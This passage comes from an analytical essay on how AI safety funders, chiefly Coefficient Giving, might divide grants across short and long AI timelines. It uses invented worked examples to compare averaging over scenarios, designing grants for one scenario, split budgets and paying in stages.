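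The 10–25% growth rate is based on the growth of the effective altruism movement. Its membership grew by 10–20% a year from 2015 to 2020, and the money its donors had committed grew by about 24% a year, excluding FTX. By contrast, Manifund's figures suggest that the main AI safety funders will give more than three times as much in 2026 as the roughly $550 million they gave in 2025. At Forethought's rates, tripling would take five to twelve years.

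Forethought's rates describe people and committed wealth, while Manifund adds up yearly grants, which can triple without donors becoming richer if they spend faster. Faster spending is the relevant change here because Forethought doubted that the field could absorb money quickly. The figures can't show whether the new grants do as much good per dollar as the old ones.

Absorbing tens of billions would still be much harder than absorbing $2 billion. Coefficient Giving's staff write in *ai safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions within several years. The staff expect a new grantmaker to direct at least $30 million in the first year, and perhaps more than $100 million. At those rates, distributing an extra $10 billion a year would take between 100 and 330 new grantmakers. The funders on Manifund's list have about 110 staff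 in total.

A reader objected that five established organisations could each use another $10 million immediately. Coefficient Giving replied that some of them want other donors, some uses of the money fall below its funding bar, and staff have no time to reassess every grantee every few months. Even if the reader is right, the five gaps total only $50 million. They are a good opportunity for a smaller donor but have little bearing on what to do with billions.

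AI labour could ease part of the staffing problem. In April, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research described an automated system that could complete parts of straightforward safety projects that would take a person a day to a few weeks. He expected that AI would soon be able to do many weeks of well-specified safety research fairly reliably. Forethought had associated large purchases of AI labour with later, slower scenarios, but a funder may now be able to buy some before the end of 2027.

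In *There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety*, a researcher at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, calls for grants of that size to pay for computing and AI models, and for total safety spending of $1–50 billion a year within two to three years. The paper assumes short timelines, so it differs from Forethought mostly on how likely each timeline is, which Forethought's comparison leaves out. It also disputes Forethought's view that funders cannot use large amounts of money quickly.

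Human judgement still limits how much AI labour a funder can use. Greenblatt's biggest obstacle was that the AI made poor choices and overrated some results. He often compensated by having it do more work of lower value. If one researcher could direct and check $1 million of AI work a year, spending a $100 million grant in a year would require 100 researchers, more than Resolution expects to employ two years after its launch. The same tools could also speed up AI progress in general and bring the deadline closer.

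As a rough calculation, suppose each dollar spent well lowers takeover risk three times as much in the 2027 scenario as in the 2035 one, because the risk is higher and fewer people are working on it. Suppose also that the funder could spend all its money well by 2035. If the two dates are equally likely, aiming at 2027 is better when the funder can spend at least 43% of the money well by then on Taylor's estimates, or 52% on MacAskill's. If 2027 is twice as likely as 2035, the threshold falls to 21–26%. If 2035 is 2.5 times as likely as 2027, aiming at 2035 is better even if the funder could spend all the money well by 2027.

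The advice to wait for 2035 therefore still holds for a funder with billions to spend who thinks 2035 is much more likely. It is weaker for a funder with a few million dollars, or one who can expand a team that already knows how to use AI labour. Funders also have less time left to prepare for 2027. Almost two years remained until the end of 2027 when Forethought published the note, but only one will remain for a grant made at the end of 2026. A project that needs six months to hire and a year to do the research would miss that date, however much AI labour it could buy.

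## Averaging over timelines or funding for one scenario: Coefficient Giving

A funder who can't tell whether 2027 or 2035 is the better target could put some money and staff toward each. Coefficient Giving has worked roughly this way since 2025. One of its teams plans for transformative AI within the next few years. Its other AI teams each cover a theme, such as technical research or policy, and Coefficient Giving says they hedge across possible timelines.

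Coefficient Giving's approach combines two methods. Averaging weights each scenario by its probability, using the formula from the first section. Conditioning means designing or choosing a grant as if one scenario were true. The two methods can lead to opposite decisions about the same grant, so a funder who uses both needs to know when to use each.

### The short-timelines team

Claire Zabel leads Coefficient Giving's Short Timelines Special Projects team. In the *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger traces the team to a goal from early 2025 to respond faster if timelines turned out to be short. He admits that for several years he half expected AI progress to slow down, and that people with short timelines predicted its pace better than he did. He still describes the organization's AI giving as diversified, with most bets on work that looks good in many different futures.

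The team uses "short timelines" to mean one to four years, according to Coefficient Giving's *Research Officer / Senior Researcher / Research Director (GCR)*, a 2026 job advertisement. An earlier advertisement, Coefficient Giving's *Senior Generalist Roles on our Global Catastrophic Risks Team*, described a narrower scenario, in which AI also arrives before most of the people who will have to deal with it understand how fast it is progressing.

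The team's mission is to ensure that if money can improve the outcome in such a world, it does. Coefficient Giving's *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists* explains that Zabel's team focuses less on grants than the other teams do. The team also writes proposals for organisations that don't exist yet, looks for people to found them, does its own research and works with companies.

In 2026 the team was hiring for two research programmes. The first is to find projects that could each use tens of billions of dollars. A typical question is how nonprofits could get computing power before or during an intelligence explosion, when AI speeds up AI research so much that progress becomes extremely fast. The second is to study which physical technologies could follow, such as nanotechnology or self-replicating machines, and what might delay them.

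There is much less public evidence of what the team has funded. In its 2026 update, Coefficient Giving describes four large grants, to Resolution, Tsimerman's mathematics institute, Redwood Research and Epoch AI, but doesn't credit the team with any of them. It names the grantmakers responsible for only two, so the team may have had a part in the others.

### Three grants under two forecasts

An example with invented values shows how the two methods differ. AI arrives within four years in the early scenario, in about eight years in the middle one and in about 18 in the late one. There are three grants of equal cost. One pays for emergency planning for a sudden jump in AI capabilities, one builds general capacity by training people and strengthening organisations, and one funds theory that takes about six years. The two forecasts come from the first section.

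| Grant | Early AI | Middle | Late | Average with probabilities 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | Average with probabilities 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency planning | 90 | 20 | 5 | 36.5 | 60.5 |
| General capacity | 30 | 60 | 60 | 51 | 42 |
| Slow theory | 0 | 50 | 100 | 50 | 25 |

The averages give the right ranking for a funder who wants to do the most expected good. General capacity ranks first under the first forecast, even though it is not the best grant either if AI arrives early or if it arrives late. Emergency planning ranks first under the second forecast.

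If the middle scenario stays a third more likely than the late one, slow theory ranks first when the chance of early AI is below about 28%. General capacity ranks first between 28% and 44%, and emergency planning ranks first above 44%. In February, Metaculus forecast about a 30% chance of AGI by 2030, which makes general capacity and theory almost equally good. The expert panel's answers imply a chance of only about 7% over four years. Lifland and colleagues give 35–65% for 2027 alone, so a funder who believes them should probably put emergency planning first.

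Now suppose Zabel's team values the emergency plan at 90, assuming that AI arrives early, and a thematic team values the capacity grant at 51, averaging over the first forecast. Comparing these two values is a mistake, because it makes the plan look almost twice as good when its average under the same forecast is only 36.5. If both teams assumed early AI, they would compare 90 with 30, which is right only for someone certain that AI will be early. Teams that plan for different scenarios can easily compare mismatched values when they compete for the same money.

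The example also gives a way to measure how much a budget depends on short timelines. In November 2025, Coefficient Giving suggested a memo on this question as a possible task for a new chief of staff. A good measure is the share of a grant's average value that comes from the early scenario. Counting the dollars that go to the short-timelines team instead would be misleading, because other grants can also help if AI is early. Under the first forecast, the share is 74% for emergency planning (27 of 36.5), 18% for general capacity and zero for theory. A budget split equally among the three gets 26% of its value from the early scenario under the first forecast and 56% under the second.

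### Designing for one scenario

Averaging over timelines can rank only the grants that somebody has already thought of. In the first forecast, the mean arrival date is 9.2 years away, but the forecaster gives that date no probability. Coefficient Giving wants researchers to investigate what a foundation should fund three to six months before AI transforms the world. That question is obvious to a grantmaker who imagines AI arriving in two years, but one planning for the mean date would have little reason to ask it.

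Berger's experience supports working this way. Many of Coefficient Giving's best grants became possible only after its staff had recruited a founder or more or less created the organisation. Once there was something to fund, these grants were far above the funding bar, but staff would not have found them by comparing the applications they already had. However, a funder can look for founders without assuming a date. Coefficient Giving's Project Tailwind, launched in 2026, seeks founders of ambitious AI safety projects in general, particularly among staff at the leading AI companies.

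Grantmakers can combine the two methods by designing a grant for one scenario and then ranking it by its average value across all scenarios. In the example, the short-timelines team would devise the emergency plan because it is worth 90 if AI arrives early. The plan would then rank below general capacity under the first forecast and above it under the second.

A low ranking can also show how to improve a plan. If the emergency planners also trained permanent government staff, so that the plan was worth 40 in the middle scenario and 30 in the late one, its average under the first forecast would rise to 52, just enough to beat general capacity. Its value if AI arrives early would stay the same. Coefficient Giving has a short-timelines team partly because it expects much of the team's work to be useful whenever AI arrives. If that's true, the team's grants look more like the revised plan than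 the original, and the case for them depends less on the forecast.

Coefficient Giving also argues, less convincingly, that the cost of preparing for short timelines is probably much smaller than the harm from being unprepared for them. This shows only that preparing is better than doing nothing. Under the first forecast, the original emergency plan is worth 36.5, but funding it means giving up grants worth 51. The argument justifies funding an inexpensive team, but not moving a large budget away from better grants.

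Designing grants around one scenario has drawbacks that the averages don't show. Berger warns that funders can come to believe they have all the answers and treat grantees like subcontractors. Someone who has spent months imagining that AI arrives early may also overrate the resulting plan, so a person outside the team should estimate the plan's value in the middle and late scenarios.

### Why a split budget can still be right

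A funder making a single grant should choose the one with the highest average value across timelines. A large funder makes many grants, and the tenth emergency plan will add less than the first. Suppose the funder has $40 million, and the first $10 million spent on each kind of work is worth the average in the table. The best split then depends on how fast the value of additional money falls.

| Value of each further $10 million | Best split under the first forecast | Best split under the second forecast |
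|---|---|---|
| 50% of the $10 million before it | $10 million planning, $20 million capacity, $10 million theory | $20 million planning, $10 million capacity, $10 million theory |
| 90% of the $10 million before it | $20 million capacity, $20 million theory | $40 million planning |

When returns fall quickly, the funder should pay for all three kinds of work under either forecast. Putting each additional $10 million where it adds the most expected value leads to this split, without a separate argument for hedging. When returns fall slowly, the funder can do best by backing only one kind of work, even with a 40% chance that AI won't arrive early.

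Berger says Coefficient Giving has tried to follow the same rule, moving money between its funds until an additional dollar does about as much good in any of them. As budgets grow, he wants staff to spend less time on such comparisons and more on taking responsibility for whole problems, but he says the trade-offs remain.

Disagreement among staff is another reason to split a budget. Coefficient Giving acknowledges that its staff hold a wide range of views on timelines. If half of them accept the first forecast and half the second, and both groups have equally good records, their combined probabilities are 0.45, 0.35 and 0.2. Emergency planning is then worth 48.5 on average, general capacity 46.5 and theory 37.5. If each group funds its favourite, one grant goes to planning and one to capacity, and together they are worth 95. Two planning grants would be worth 97 if the second were as good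 as the first, but the split is better if the second is more than about 4% worse.

Critics of pooled giving similarly object that when an adviser combines many donors' money, a single compromise replaces each donor's own view of what will happen and what would help. This objection matters for Coefficient Giving, which directed more than $200 million in 2025 from donors other than Good Ventures, its largest funding partner. In the example, a donor with the first forecast who joined a pool using the combined one could end up funding emergency planning. By that donor's own estimate, this would do 28% less good than a capacity grant (36.5 instead of 51).

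This is a loss only if the donor's forecast is better than the combined one. The criticism is more convincing when applied to the search for projects, because a donor with an unusual forecast may notice opportunities that a group with average views would never consider. Zabel's team protects one such view within a large funder. People who expect AI to arrive late have no equivalent, since none of the other four teams in Coefficient Giving's global catastrophic risks division is devoted to that scenario.

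Berger's example suggests what a funder might miss without such a view. In 2019 Coefficient Giving made a first grant of $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Its first group had five fellows. It now trains around 100 people at a time, several times a year, and says more than 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. A funder planning only for AI by 2023 would have had little reason to fund it. However, Berger picked this grant because it succeeded, so it can't show how often early grants to build capacity succeed.

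### Paying in stages

A funder who expects to learn more about timelines can pay for part of a grant now and decide on the rest later. Suppose the funder pays a fifth of the cost of one of the three grants and learns a year later whether AI will arrive early. The funder then spends the rest of the money on emergency planning if AI will arrive early, and on theory if it won't. A planning project that starts after that year is worth half as much per dollar as one already under way. Starting theory a year late does no harm, because the work would still be ready before the middle scenario.

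| Grant that gets the first payment | Average value if the funder commits everything now | Average value if the funder decides after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency planning | 36.5 | 68.9 |
| General capacity | 51 | 61.0 |
| Slow theory | 50 | 60.8 |

These figures use the first forecast. Emergency planning moves from last place to first because delay damages it most and the funder can stop funding it at little cost if AI does not arrive early. General capacity is the best choice for a funder who has to commit everything today, but it gains less because part of its appeal was that it did reasonably well in every scenario.

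Nobody will learn the arrival date for certain in a year, but the funder may want to start with planning even if clear news is unlikely. If there is no news and the remaining money goes to general capacity, starting with planning is worth 2.9 less than funding capacity from the beginning. If there is clear news, it is worth 7.9 more. Starting with planning is therefore better when the chance of clear news is above about 27%. Forecasts can change a lot in a few weeks, as Lifland and colleagues' dates did in November 2026 because of a METR report, although other forecasters read the same evidence differently.

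Paying in stages may also make it harder for grantees to hire experienced people, since only a year of money is guaranteed. If the funder plans to fund theory unless AI turns out to be early, stages raise the expected value from 50 to 60.8. That gain disappears if uncertainty about later funding makes the finished theory worth about 22% less. Reviewing the grant twice also takes the funder's staff time.

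Funding in stages helped ARIA when it cancelled its £18 million award, because it had offered only £1 million for preparing proposals. Part of Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution is also conditional, but the conditions don't concern timelines. A funder who wants to learn about timelines could add a review that depends on them, for example after METR's next measurement of how much AI speeds up AI research. The grantee would then know in advance what might end the funding.

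The short-timelines team seems to apply the same idea to its staff. Coefficient Giving warns applicants that the team could make significant changes to its focus in quick succession, and that people who want to spend a year on one question may be unhappy there.

### What splitting costs

A split chosen under one forecast can be wrong under another. Suppose the funder in the $40 million example fixes the shares that are best under the first forecast and keeps them after accepting the second. This loses 6% of the achievable value if each further $10 million is worth half as much as the one before, and 39% if it is worth 90% as much. Fixed shares therefore lose the most value when extra money for one kind of work remains nearly as useful as earlier money, which is also when a split is hardest to justify.

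Coefficient Giving doesn't appear to keep its shares fixed. The new research lead it advertised for would advise on how priorities should change when timelines change and how to divide scarce staff among the teams. Staff are harder to move than money, because a funder can redirect next month's grants after a new forecast, but a specialist in nanotechnology can't become an expert on state legislation that quickly.

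Hiring for a separate team also takes time that short timelines may not allow. Coefficient Giving advertised for a chief of staff for Zabel's team with a deadline of 23 November 2025. The current chief of staff joined in May 2026, according to his staff profile, *Moritz von Knebel*. Those six months are an eighth of the team's planning period if AI is four years away, and half of it if AI is one year away.

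The kind of work the team does also takes many staff hours. Berger reports that helping to create a new grantee initially takes far more work per dollar than expanding an existing one. Suppose the emergency plan needs a new organisation and takes three times as many staff hours as the capacity grant. If staff hours limit the funder, the right comparison is value per hour. Even under the second forecast, the plan is worth about 20 per unit of staff time, compared with 42 for general capacity. It is the better use of time only if it needs less than 1.44 times as many hours as the capacity grant (60.5/42).

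In Berger's experience, new organisations can prove worth the extra work later, because they can absorb more money and do more good as they grow. In March 2026 he expected some teams to found organisations that could grow substantially in 2027 and 2028. If Coefficient Giving had to choose, he preferred that growth to a quick increase in spending. That preference makes sense if AI arrives in the 2030s. If it arrives in 2027, most of the growth comes too late, and a new organisation has to do enough good in its first year to justify the staff hours spent on it.

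A central team that averages over all scenarios could avoid some of these drawbacks by giving every grantmaker the same forecast and sharing staff between projects. But it might delay urgent work while it makes easier grants. Berger notes that expanding existing grantees and creating new ones compete for the same grantmaker time. A separate team could reserve some of that time for projects that have no organisation to apply for funding.

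### Ignoring scenarios in which nothing helps

Some people go further than designing grants for one scenario and plan only for scenarios in which they can still make a difference. A theorist might reason that if AI arrives in two years, their research will be useless anyway, so they should act as if there were more time. This reasoning is correct for choosing between two theory projects, because both are worth zero if AI arrives early.

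The reasoning fails if another option would help in the excluded scenario. The next table removes early AI from the second forecast and rescales the other probabilities to 0.75 and 0.25.

| Grant | Average over all scenarios | Average without early AI |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency planning | 60.5 | 16.3 |
| General capacity | 42 | 60 |
| Slow theory | 25 | 62.5 |

If the calculation leaves out the scenario where AI arrives early, the worst grant becomes the best. The theorist can't do anything about that scenario, but the funder can pay someone else to work on it. So a grantee can reasonably plan for a scenario that suits its skills, but a funder comparing grantees has to include every scenario.

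Ord makes a similar distinction in *Broad timelines*. He thinks uncertainty about arrival dates matters more for the field's combined portfolio than for what one person should do. In an interview summarised by Wiblin, he gives a median of 2038 for transformative AI but can't rule it out within nine months. He also warns that this uncertainty doesn't justify planning for whichever date is most convenient. He wants governments to prepare for early AI while they build institutions and treaties that may take many years.

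The value of zero for theory in the early scenario may also be too low. AI could change some parts of society years later than others, leaving time to use results that seemed to arrive too late. If theory were worth only 10 in that scenario, its average under the first forecast would rise from 50 to 53, which is higher than the average for general capacity.

The opposite policy is to plan only for early AI and leave the rest to later funders. Under the first forecast, a funder with this policy would choose emergency planning and get 36.5 instead of 51. But if much more money is coming, current grants will matter less in the later scenarios, so their values in the table should be lower there. Emergency planning overtakes general capacity under the first forecast once the middle and late values of both grants fall by about 45%. A funder who expects later donors to replace nearly half of what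 it could do in those scenarios therefore has a reason to concentrate on early AI, even if the chance of early AI is only 30%.

The staged example best supports Delaney's argument for preparing for earlier dates, which is that people can change plans if AI comes later. Emergency planning was the best place to start, but only because four-fifths of the money was still available when the news came. A funder who has to commit everything now can't change plans, so general capacity is the better choice. The argument also fails if the news comes too late. A six-year theory project that starts after four years of waiting finishes too late for AI that arrives in year eight, so its average under the first forecast falls from 50 to 30.
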